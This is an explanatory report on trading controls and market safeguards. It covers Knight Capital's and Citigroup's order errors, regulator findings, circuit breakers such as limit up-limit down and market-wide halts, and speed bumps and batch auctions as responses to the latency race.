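A size limit applies to one order at a time, and Knight's average trade was only about 99 shares. Knight did have a price limit, set at 9.5% from the best market price when SMARS received the parent order. It didn't apply to opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the trouble. Even without that exemption, Knight could have kept trading any stock whose price hadn't moved that far.

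The best place for a control was between SMARS and the exchanges. A separate program could have compared the child orders leaving SMARS with the parent orders that had entered it, and blocked any excess. In the invented example, it would have stopped the sixth purchase of 100 shares. Power Peg had once used its own counter for this, but a mistake inside Power Peg could disable that counter, while a separate check would have kept working.

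The limit on messages is cruder. SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in American shares, so a limit for the whole program would have had to be high. A limit for each customer order could have been much lower, because Power Peg made an average of nearly 19,000 trades per order.

A kill switch that only cancels unexecuted orders would have done little, since SMARS would have replaced them immediately. Somebody had to disconnect SMARS from the market, which would also have interrupted service to customers. A technician who expected to find the fault within five minutes might reasonably have hesitated, but at the average rate of loss, waiting five minutes cost $51 million. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rule set in advance, such as disconnecting SMARS whenever an unexplained position exceeds a set amount, would have let them act before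 they understood the fault. A market-wide pause would have been a poor substitute because it would have stopped every other firm too.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Nearly ten years later, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm entered an order worth more than 7,600 times the intended amount. Citigroup had far more automatic limits than Knight, and they stopped most of the order. The sales that got through still cost the firm $48 million.

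Two British regulators investigated the incident. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and large investment firms. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares in a basket, an order covering many companies. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks.

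The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system had substituted a price of minus one. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a warning box appeared with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 came from hard limits, which a trader can't override, and the rest from soft limits, which can be overridden. The list mixed the two kinds. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list.

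One soft limit, of $100 million, did apply to the basket as a whole. Its message was at the bottom of the list and should have shown the basket's total value, but because of the missing market data it showed only that the value could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second box, which correctly gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
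|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading program rejected some orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, including some from orders that it later suspended.

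The hard limits blocked any order in a single company's stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped the largest mistaken orders but missed many smaller ones. For example, an order meant to be for $200,000 became one for about $1.5 billion, which was below the $2 billion limit.

The FCA found that either of two hard limits Citigroup already used elsewhere in its business would have cancelled every order in the basket. The first capped the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had this limit since May 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the firm had never introduced it in London. The second blocked any order for more than 95% of a stock's average daily trading. In London it covered orders sent directly to exchanges but not orders sent through the trading program, as this basket was.

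A control inside the trading program suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders.

### Why the warnings didn't help

The trader believed the basket was worth $58 million, had seen a number that matched, and was used to warnings. After an earlier incident on the same desk, in November 2020, a trader had said that the warning boxes appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors reported that same year that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft limits. A soft limit depends on the judgement of the person who may have just made the mistake. The 711 messages that appeared at once also made it hard to see that anything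 unusual had happened.

The people monitoring from outside didn't notice the problem either. The team that normally monitored the program was on leave that morning and had handed over to another desk. Within six seconds, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but it didn't escalate them. While European share prices fell, its staff phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why. A separate risk team's software filtered out all but eight of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an e-mail at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

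The trader noticed at 9:07 that the desk's overall position was wrong and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30. This was almost 14 minutes after selling began at 8:56:40, and more than three minutes after the trader noticed the problem.

The loss was about a tenth of Knight's, partly because the trading program was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, in proportion to normal trading volume. By the time the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Even so, an index of continental European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. If the program had sent all the orders to the exchanges at once, the remaining limits would have had much less time to work.

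Citigroup added the $4 billion basket limit in London eleven days later and cut the limit for a single company from $2 billion to $250 million. These changes would stop the same error from happening again, but a trader who typed one extra zero would have created a basket of $580 million, well below the new basket limit. A much lower limit would have blocked ordinary business, because the client trade behind the original order was for over $1 billion. For mistakes below the limits, the firm still depends on people reading soft warnings.

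Limits also fail if they are switched off. In May 2021 Citigroup's systems sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock, over a million in all. Months earlier, staff had asked to remove a check that another system already performed, and a software bug had also disabled the control that blocked duplicate orders. Citigroup's monitoring relied on alerts from that control, so it raised none, and the exchange noticed the problem first. The fault was the same kind as Knight's, even though Citigroup had installed the right control. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them.

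The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member Tom Ogg advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Inspections in 2025 and 2026

Supervisors now seem to find pre-trade limits in place more often than good procedures for testing and installing software. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms of different sizes that trade for their own account. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. Most also had documented procedures for installing new algorithms, which firms introduced gradually, starting with small trades.

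But some firms lacked formal procedures for installing programs, or hadn't settled who was responsible for important steps. Some tested their programs against too few market conditions. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some compliance staff understood the controls poorly. Firms like these could still make a mistake such as Knight's missed server, though the limits should stop it much sooner.

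The FCA based its conclusions on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, further data and meetings. These sources are good evidence that the controls exist, but weaker evidence of how they would perform on a morning like Citigroup's, when a data feed was down and the usual team was away. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom-of-information request, states that the regulator had required formal attestations from two firms and had made no further data requests since the review.

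Supervisors haven't applied the European rules uniformly either. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) issued guidance to national regulators because their practices had diverged on pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing. The guidance also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists faults the regulator has found at brokers, and several closely resemble those at Knight and Citigroup. Some brokers exempted some types of orders from their price controls, as Knight had exempted orders for the opening auction. Others raised limits temporarily without making sure they were later restored, much as Citigroup left its pandemic threshold in place. FINRA also found brokers that set limits too high for their business, or relied on several control systems without checking what a customer was doing across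 all of them. The list doesn't give the number of brokers at fault, so it doesn't show whether these problems are becoming rarer. FINRA recommends that firms have a supervisor separately review the reasons staff give for releasing an order after a soft warning, and that they regularly test whether their hard limits block orders.

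## Circuit breakers tested in 2015, 2016 and 2020

Circuit breakers are automatic rules that pause trading in a security or a whole market when prices cross a set threshold. Exchanges use them because a firm's internal limits can stop its own faulty program, but not a panic in which hundreds of firms all stay within their limits. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved the two systems that American exchanges still use, one for individual securities and one for the whole market.

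### Price bands for a single share

The system for individual securities, limit up-limit down (LULD), prevents a share from trading too far from its recent price. It replaced the simpler five-minute halts introduced in June 2010.

The reference price is the average price of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. It stays in force for at least 30 seconds, and changes only if the new average differs from it by 1% or more. The limits on either side are:

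price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The percentage is 5% for large companies' shares and the more heavily traded funds, and 10% for most other securities. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands. For large companies, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

If a large company's reference price is $25.00, a 5% limit in each direction lets the share trade between $23.75 and $26.25. A big seller might sell to every buyer bidding $23.75 or more and still have 10,000 shares on offer at $23.75, which puts the share in a "limit state". If buyers take all 10,000 shares or the seller cancels the offer within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, according to the LULD Plan's overview, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five. Orders collect during the pause, and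 the exchange then holds an auction to reopen trading at a single price.

The 15-second wait before a trading pause filters out most false alarms. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 pauses, so about 89% of limit states ended without a pause. The shares of the thousand or so largest companies together had fewer than one pause a day.

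A steady fall can stay within the bands because the reference price follows the market down. If the $25 share falls by 25 cents every minute, with trades spread evenly, it will be about 62 cents below its five-minute average. It may be perhaps 87 cents below the reference price if that hasn't yet been updated. Both gaps are well inside the band, so the share can lose 10% of its value in ten minutes without a pause.

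### Halts for the whole market

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. If the index falls 7%, all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes, and the same happens at 13%. Each of these halts can occur only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, whatever the time. A central data processor receives a new index value every second and sends out the message that starts a halt.

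The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the thresholds have moved up and down since the first version. The exchanges and FINRA formed the group at the SEC's request, with advisers from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and several high-frequency firms.

After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, the exchanges set thresholds for halting trading at falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12% and 19%. As the Dow rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but that October a fall of only 4.54% halted trading. When trading resumed, prices fell to the second threshold, which closed the market for the day with the Dow down 7.2%.

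SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence that the market had run out of buyers. The consensus was that the two thresholds were too close together and that the prospect of an early close might have encouraged people to sell.

The exchanges changed the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. These proved too high in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% without triggering a halt. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have triggered one, because the crash happened after 2:30 p.m., when the first threshold no longer applied. The present rule would probably have stopped the whole market for 15 minutes that afternoon, whereas CME's pause in the E-mini lasted five seconds.

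According to Sandberg, such a trigger should fire whenever a halt is needed, avoid false alarms, and measure the right thing. The 1997 thresholds failed this test by producing false alarms, and the 1998 thresholds failed it by missing the flash crash.

The test is hard to apply because people disagree about when a halt is needed. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some price collapses to bank runs, in which people rush to get out because they expect others to do the same. A halt can help in a run by giving buyers time to arrive. If shares have fallen because companies are worth less, a halt mostly delays the new price. Prices fall in both cases, so a threshold based on price alone can't distinguish them.

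### Funds without a price, August 2015

On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy led to heavy selling around the world. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange began trading after the normal 9:30 opening because the exchange was opening them by hand, according to The TRADE's account of an SEC staff research note. Between 9:30 and 9:45, over a fifth of the shares in the S&P 500 and over two-fifths of those in the Nasdaq-100 traded at least 10% below their previous close.

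The late openings caused particular trouble for exchange-traded funds, which hold shares in companies and trade on an exchange themselves. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, much as they keep SPY close to the E-mini. That morning, many of the holdings had no current price, so a firm that saw a fund trading 15% below its last close couldn't easily tell whether it was cheap. If the firm bought the fund, it couldn't reliably protect itself by selling the fund's holdings, because many of them hadn't opened.

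LULD paused trading 1,278 times that day, about thirty times the daily average for 2025. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* cites the SEC's note that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. The other 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

The bands can slow a recovery as well as a fall. If a fund worth $25 has a 5% band and reopens at $20 after a pause, it can rise only to $21 before reaching the upper limit. If each limit leads to a pause and each auction reopens the fund at that limit, it will pause at $21.00, $22.05, $23.15 and $24.31 before it can get back to $25. Those pauses take 20 minutes in total, even if everyone already agrees that the fund is too cheap. Meanwhile, firms can't use its price to value anything else.

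Late openings don't fully explain the price swings, because the largest fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 also had extreme swings even though every share listed on Nasdaq opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that 302 of 1,569 funds had a pause. They traced the pauses to a surge in trading volume and a withdrawal of standing offers. Funds were more likely to pause if they moved closely with the S&P 500 or if their shares usually traded less often. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, investors' orders to sell at any available price pushed prices down further.

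By Sandberg's test, the bands detected sudden moves well but gave too many false alarms. They also compared a fund's price with its own price over the last five minutes, when they should mainly have compared it with the value of the fund's holdings. Three years later, Sandberg warned that triggers based on price and volume could miss changes in how prices move together, and that circuit breakers could create a false sense of security about events their designers hadn't foreseen. The bands' designers were thinking of the flash crash, when shares traded for a cent. The bands may well have prevented such prices in 2015, but nobody can know how far the funds would have fallen without them.

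No market-wide halt occurred, because the S&P 500 fell less than 6%. The index may have understated the fall while many of its stocks had not yet opened for trading. S&P later changed the calculation to use prices from all exchanges.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide trading halts at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall would trigger a first halt, and a 7% fall would end trading for the day. The rule halted trading on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then abolished it, as MIT Sloan reports.

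The thresholds were close to those that had failed in New York in 1997, when trading paused after a fall of 4.5% and ended for the day at about 7%. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do so as soon as trading resumed.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the halts on both days failed to stabilise the market and delayed the absorption of information into prices.

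China's rule did worst on Sandberg's test. Its thresholds were low enough that it halted trading twice in a week, and there is little sign that either halt helped. The index could have been a reasonable measure of panic, but not if people were selling because of the rule.

### The magnet effect

As prices approach the threshold for a halt, traders hurry to sell before trading stops, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that people would bring trades forward and that this could make prices more volatile, which the halt was meant to prevent. The paper also considered a halt covering both a main market and a smaller one. In that case, traders move to the smaller market, and the volatility moves with them.

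Simple arithmetic shows when hurrying makes sense. Let *p* be the chance of a halt before an investor can finish selling at a normal pace, *c* the expected cost of being unable to sell during the halt, and *s* the extra cost of selling in a hurry. The investor should hurry if

p × c > s

Suppose hurrying to sell costs 0.5% of the value of the shares. If a halt would last until the next day and being stuck would cost 3%, the investor should hurry once the chance of a halt exceeds about 17%. If the halt would last 15 minutes and being stuck would cost only 0.6%, the threshold is 83%. Each hurried sale lowers the price and raises the chance of a halt for everyone else, so a few nervous sellers can cause other investors to hurry too.

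*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a fuller model in which investors anticipate the halt and prices adjust to their trading. As the market nears the threshold, volatility rises sharply, trading surges, and large falls become more likely than large rises. The paper reports that market data support these predictions. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) found that having a circuit breaker made the market more likely to reach the price that triggers it. In the published paper's model, halts can leave investors better or worse off overall.

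In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee suggested raising the first American threshold from 7% back to 10%, citing some evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market's losses approached 7%. The exchanges kept the 7% threshold, which had never triggered a halt when the pandemic began.

### Four halts in ten days, March 2020

The S&P 500 crossed the 7% threshold four times between 9 and 18 March 2020.

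| Date | Halt began (New York time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. All of the more than 9,000 securities stopped in time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Few of the index's shares were individually paused when the market halted (three on 9 March, one on 18 March and none on the other days), so individual pauses didn't leave gaps in the index as they might have in 2015. On 16 March, however, the index crossed the threshold one second after 9:30, before most of its shares had had an opening auction.

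The connection to the futures market in Chicago worked least well. CME didn't receive the automatic halt message, so its staff learned of the halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that time. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

The delay did little harm because everyone expected the halts. On the first three days, the E-mini had already fallen to its 5% limit overnight, and on all four days the exchanges had opened the call before the index reached 7%. March 2020 was therefore a good test of whether the market could stop and restart, but not of how it would handle a sudden, unexpected crash.

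It's less certain that the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to do so without causing harm. It found that prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed, and that the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary January openings. The group also concluded that the later fluctuations were at January levels, but its detailed analysis supports this only for exchange-traded products. Fluctuations in other shares settled at a higher level, similar to other volatile days that spring.

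The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, also found that market conditions generally improved after the halts. But halts begin when the market is most disorderly, so some improvement is likely afterwards even if the halt does nothing. The halts stopped trading in every share, so there was no similar group still trading to compare them with. Both studies came from organisations that run the halts or represent those who do.

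The two studies' conclusions about the magnet effect differ from those of Chen and colleagues. The Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March, then reversed before reaching the 7% threshold. On 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching the second threshold at 13%. The index also fell below the 7% threshold after every halt, which the group took as a sign that the market wasn't settling at a level tied to the threshold. This last argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns how the market approaches a threshold, not where prices settle after a halt.

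The federation's evidence is more direct. Global Trading reports that the federation found traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, when a magnet effect should have made them hurry. But there were only four halts, and the one on 16 March came too soon after the opening to show how traders behaved as it approached.

The length of the halt could explain much of the difference between China and the United States. A seller who had not sold before the market fell 7% had to wait 15 minutes in New York but until the next day in China. The magnet effect is probably real but weak when halts are short and the next threshold is far away. That may not hold for the American 20% threshold, which would close the market for the day and has never been reached.

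The March halts do better on Sandberg's test than the other two episodes. Only exceptional falls triggered them. The index had fallen 7% or more below the previous close only 16 times since 1962, including these four. It is harder to say whether all four halts were needed. Hui Chen asked in MIT Sloan's article whether the market had to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock". The pandemic had reduced the value of many companies, and halting trading could not reverse that.

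The S&P 500 also worked well as the measure of market declines for the circuit breakers. The Working Group considered using the price of the E-mini or the SPY fund, but rejected both because one burst of orders can distort the price of a single security. On 21 December 2020, a rush of sweep orders lifted SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. An index averages hundreds of prices, so a jump like that in one of them barely changes it. The drawback is that the circuit breakers depend on one company's calculation. S&P ran it in three data centres, but the group still considered it a single point of failure and asked for an independent backup.

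### The rules in late 2026

The review left the thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% unchanged. When the rule's trial period ended in 2022, the New York Stock Exchange's new version required the exchange to take part in all industry-wide tests of the halts and to join the other exchanges in reporting on any future halt, according to an SEC release.

CME made larger changes in October 2020. It widened the E-mini's overnight limit from 5% to 7%, so that traders could see before the opening whether shares were heading for a halt. The E-mini also now reopens ten minutes into a 15-minute halt in shares, so traders can see its price for five minutes before shares resume trading.

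Exchanges have also changed how they reopen funds. In March 2020, some had a rule that delayed a reopening auction if its price would be too far from the previous price. Funds reopened under this rule were less likely to pause again within half an hour than those reopened without it, and Nasdaq has since adopted a similar rule. Such rules address the repeated pauses of August 2015 more directly than wider bands would.

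Longer trading hours have required new bands. Five exchanges have conditional approval to trade shares overnight, and *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) gives the scheduled start as 6 December 2026. Overnight trading already happens on smaller electronic venues but accounts for only about 0.9% of share volume, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026). With so few buyers and sellers, a modest order can move a price a long way.

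The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The bands are based on two reference prices, the official close and the last sale of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. (National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) gives 7:30 p.m. instead.) The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher.

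If a share closes at $25 and falls to $22 on bad news in the evening, it can trade overnight between $17.60 and $30.00, and those limits stay fixed until 4 a.m. During the day, a $25 share of a large company can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25, but those limits move with the price.

LULD bands don't apply between 4 a.m. and the 9:30 opening. The exchanges chose this because companies often publish results before the opening, and prices need room to move in response. Market-wide halts can't be triggered before 9:30 either. The trading firm Optiver has called for coordinated halts in shares and futures to cover these earlier hours too.

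When a share reaches its overnight limit, trades beyond the limit are forbidden, but trading inside the price band can continue without an automatic pause. The listing exchange may halt the share for the rest of the overnight session if orders keep arriving outside the band or if the band is preventing the market from finding a price. The exchange's staff must notice the problem, even at 2 a.m., and judge that a halt is needed.

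## Speed bumps and batch auctions

Speed bumps and batch auctions are meant to make it less profitable to be first. They operate all day, whereas circuit breakers and kill switches act when something has gone wrong. A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. Batch auctions, which Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed as a solution to the speed race, execute all the orders from a short interval together at one price.

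Removing the reward for speed wouldn't necessarily prevent crashes. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) argues that frequent batch auctions would soften price movements only for orders smaller than the volume that normally trades in one auction interval. To steady a market this way, an exchange would have to hold auctions only about once an hour. Just before CME's pause on 6 May 2010, about 360 E-mini contracts were trading every 100 milliseconds, far fewer than the 75,000 in the large sale.

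### Thirty-eight miles of fibre

The best-known speed bump belongs to IEX, which the SEC approved as a stock exchange in June 2016. According to JD Supra's *IEX*, incoming orders pass through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The National Law Review's *SEC Approves IEX National Securities Exchange and Issues Interpretation to Allow IEX* adds that the exchange's replies are delayed by the same amount.

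A uniform delay doesn't by itself change who wins a race. Suppose a market maker on IEX tries to cancel an out-of-date offer while a rival tries to accept it. Both messages go through the coil, so they arrive 350 microseconds later but in the same order.

The delay does protect orders that the exchange itself reprices. A pegged order's price follows the best prices on other exchanges. IEX's matching computer receives those prices without the added delay, so it can update a pegged order before a fast trader's order gets through the coil.

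For example, the best prices elsewhere are $20.00 to buy and $20.02 to sell, and a pension fund has pegged its buy order on IEX to the midpoint, $20.01. Those prices then fall by four cents. A fast trader tries to sell to the fund at $20.01, but while that order is in the coil, IEX lowers the fund's price to $19.97. The fund avoids overpaying by four cents a share.

But a pegged order only copies prices others have set. To offer a better price than anyone else, a market maker has to quote a fixed price, and the coil doesn't protect that quote.

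The exchange's own business also has to go through the delay. IEX originally planned to exempt its routing program, which forwards customers' orders to other exchanges. Critics objected that this would give the program an unfair advantage, and IEX changed the design to give the program the same 350-microsecond delay as an independent broker, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors’ Exchange, LLC* (2016).

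### A delay for one side only

In 2019 the exchange company Cboe proposed a speed bump that would also protect fixed prices. Its EDGA exchange would wait up to four milliseconds before processing any incoming order that could trade immediately. Market makers could still cancel or change their standing offers without delay.

Cboe based the length of the delay on how long signals take to arrive from Chicago. The SEC's *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) gives the one-way time as 4.005 milliseconds by microwave and 7.75 by ordinary fibre. With the four-millisecond speed bump, a trader using microwaves could accept an old offer no sooner than 8.005 milliseconds after the price moved in Chicago. A market maker using fibre could cancel the offer about a quarter of a millisecond earlier.

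The SEC rejected the proposal in February 2020, partly because it would have delayed ordinary investors' orders as well as high-speed traders'. Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares and sends orders for 1,000 each to EDGA and two other exchanges in New Jersey. Two of the orders trade at once. While EDGA holds the third, a market maker there sees the other two trades, guesses that a large buyer is active, and raises its price. Cboe had chosen a four-millisecond delay to match the difference in travel time between fibre and microwave signals from Chicago, but news from an exchange a few miles away arrives much sooner, so the market maker would have more than enough time to change its price.

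The SEC also found Cboe's evidence insufficient. Cboe had presented charts for six securities without explaining why they were representative, and hadn't estimated how much of EDGA's trading responded to futures prices. The delay would have applied to every share on the exchange, even those with no related future in Chicago, and market makers wouldn't have had to offer better prices in return.

American law puts the burden of proof on the exchange, so the decision means only that Cboe hadn't made its case and doesn't show that the delay would have harmed investors. Cboe had argued that the only way to find out who would benefit was to try the delay. A trial limited to securities closely tied to a futures contract might have addressed both sides' concerns. According to the Wall Street Journal's reporting in CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020), the decision stopped the spread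 of speed bumps on American stock exchanges, at least temporarily.

Canada's Alpha exchange had introduced a similar one-sided delay, varying at random between one and three milliseconds, in September 2015. The SEC's order summarises the dispute over the delay's effects. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Haoming Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that, across several exchanges, market makers withdrew offers ahead of incoming orders 46% more than before. A joint study by the Bank of Canada and Canada's brokerage regulator found no harm to the market as a whole. But a critic of the EDGA plan pointed out that the same study had found higher trading costs for some institutional investors.

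Citadel Securities, a large market maker that opposed the EDGA plan, calculated that when buyers used up all the offers at a price, 70% to 80% of the volume on offer at Alpha disappeared without trading, compared with 20% to 30% at other Canadian exchanges. Citadel had an interest in the outcome, but its result agrees with that of Chen and colleagues.

These findings can all be true, because a delay that moves costs from market makers to large investors may leave the market's averages unchanged. Cboe pointed to larger trades on Alpha as a benefit. The SEC's Investor Advocate replied that the Canadian study didn't show that investors would gain. The Alpha evidence therefore supports the SEC's worry about large orders better than it supports Cboe's hope for better prices.

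### The same news in a batch auction

A batch auction protects the market maker without giving it a head start. Take the model of the speed race, in which the market maker is one of five trading firms. A share is worth $20.00, and the market maker offers 100 shares at $20.01. The E-mini then jumps, and the share is worth $20.06. To make the market maker harder to protect, suppose it has kept its old cable and hears the news two milliseconds after the other four firms.

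In a continuous market it loses every time. The fastest of the four buys 100 shares at $20.01 and gains $5.

Now suppose the exchange collects orders for 100 milliseconds without showing them to anyone, then executes them together. If the news arrives halfway through the interval, the market maker has plenty of time to withdraw its offer, and no one gains from having heard first. The market maker is too late only if the interval ends during its two-millisecond disadvantage. *Libra* (2019) gives the chance that two traders' messages land in the same batch as

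(L − d) / L

where *L* is the length of the interval and *d* is how far the slower trader lags behind. Here it is (100 − 2)/100, or 98%.

In the other 2% of cases, the four fast firms' orders meet the old offer in the auction. The orders are for 100 shares each and arrive a few microseconds apart.

| Firm | Arrives | Highest price it will pay | Continuous market | Batch auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
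| A | First | $20.02 | Buys at $20.01 | Buys nothing |
| B | Second | $20.04 | Buys nothing | Buys nothing |
| C | Third | $20.05 | Buys nothing | Buys nothing |
| D | Fourth | $20.06 | Buys nothing | Buys at $20.06 |

The exchange looks for a price at which buyers want exactly as many shares as sellers are offering. At $20.05, C and D want 200 shares in total, but only 100 are for sale. At $20.06, only D is willing to buy, so the trade takes place at that price. D gets the shares because it bid the most, even though it arrived last, but it gains nothing because $20.06 is what each share is worth. The market maker loses nothing on the trade, even though it never managed to cancel.

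Batch auctions nearly eliminate the reward for a faster link. In the earlier example, out-of-date offers were worth $10 a minute to whoever reached them first. With 100-millisecond auctions, a two-millisecond lead helps in one case out of fifty, so it is worth at most 20 cents a minute, and less if several fast firms bid against one another. Market makers could then charge investors a narrower spread.

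### Waiting, splitting and the last millisecond

The most direct objection is that everyone has to wait. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) stresses that this includes traders who lose a lot by waiting. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reports a simulation in which an ordinary exchange gave traders 52% more total benefit than a batch auction, partly because the most urgent traders had to wait half the interval between auctions on average. The size of that gap depends on how much the simulated traders lose by waiting, and nobody has good figures for how much real traders lose in 50 milliseconds. The loss is surely tiny for a pension fund that spends a day buying shares. It may be larger for a firm that buys SPY and wants to sell the E-mini at the same moment, since the E-mini's price can move before the auction is over.

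The length of the interval also involves a trade-off. Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu, whose work Aldridge summarises, calculated that when news arrives at random, auctions should happen far more often than news does. Auctions every 100 milliseconds meet that condition, since there would be 600 a minute against two jumps a minute in the example. But if the interval were shortened to 3 milliseconds, a market maker two milliseconds slower than its rivals would be in the same batch as them only a third of the time.

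Another objection is that trading would split between exchanges. If one exchange holds auctions while its competitors trade continuously, prices keep moving elsewhere between its auctions, which may end up copying those prices. This has largely happened in Europe, where several exchanges run short auctions alongside continuous trading. Aldridge reports that the European regulator ESMA reviewed these auctions in 2019 and found that traders had tied 99.9% of their orders to prices set on other markets. About 80% of the trades took place exactly halfway between the best continuous buying and selling prices.

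That counts against batch auctions as a way to discover prices. However, the European auctions grew after new limits on dark trading, in which traders don't display their orders beforehand, so many of their users may have wanted a substitute for dark trading rather than an escape from the speed race. The European auctions also don't show how auctions would work as the main market.

Firms might also race to be the last to send an order before the interval ends, because waiting lets them use the latest news. Hiding the orders helps, because late bidders can't learn from earlier bids. A faster firm could still react to news in the last moments of each interval, but this is the 2% advantage from the example, whereas in a continuous market it would have an advantage on every piece of news. The exchange could reduce that 2% further by ending intervals at random times.

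### Exchanges that sell speed

Even if batch auctions would save investors money, an exchange may have little reason to introduce them. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) estimates that the main American stock exchanges charge an average of only one cent per 100 shares for each side of a trade. Competition keeps this fee low because a program can send its order to whichever exchange is cheapest. But only Nasdaq can rent out space beside Nasdaq's computers. The paper estimates that the three main exchange groups made between $675 million and $790 million in 2015 from co-location, fast connections and fast data, several times what they made from trading fees. Assuming 10% annual growth, it puts the figure for 2022 at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

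In their model, the first exchange to end latency arbitrage would win business and could charge more for trading, because investors would save money there. This answers part of the objection about splitting the market, since programs that already compare every exchange would quickly find the better deal. But once rivals copy the design, trading fees fall back to almost nothing, and exchanges can no longer earn much from selling speed either.

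Say each exchange earns $10 million a year from selling speed. The first to switch to batch auctions earns $25 million in its first year, but then its rivals copy it and that income disappears. After three years, it has earned less than the $30 million it would have made by not switching. If every exchange expects this, none of them will switch.

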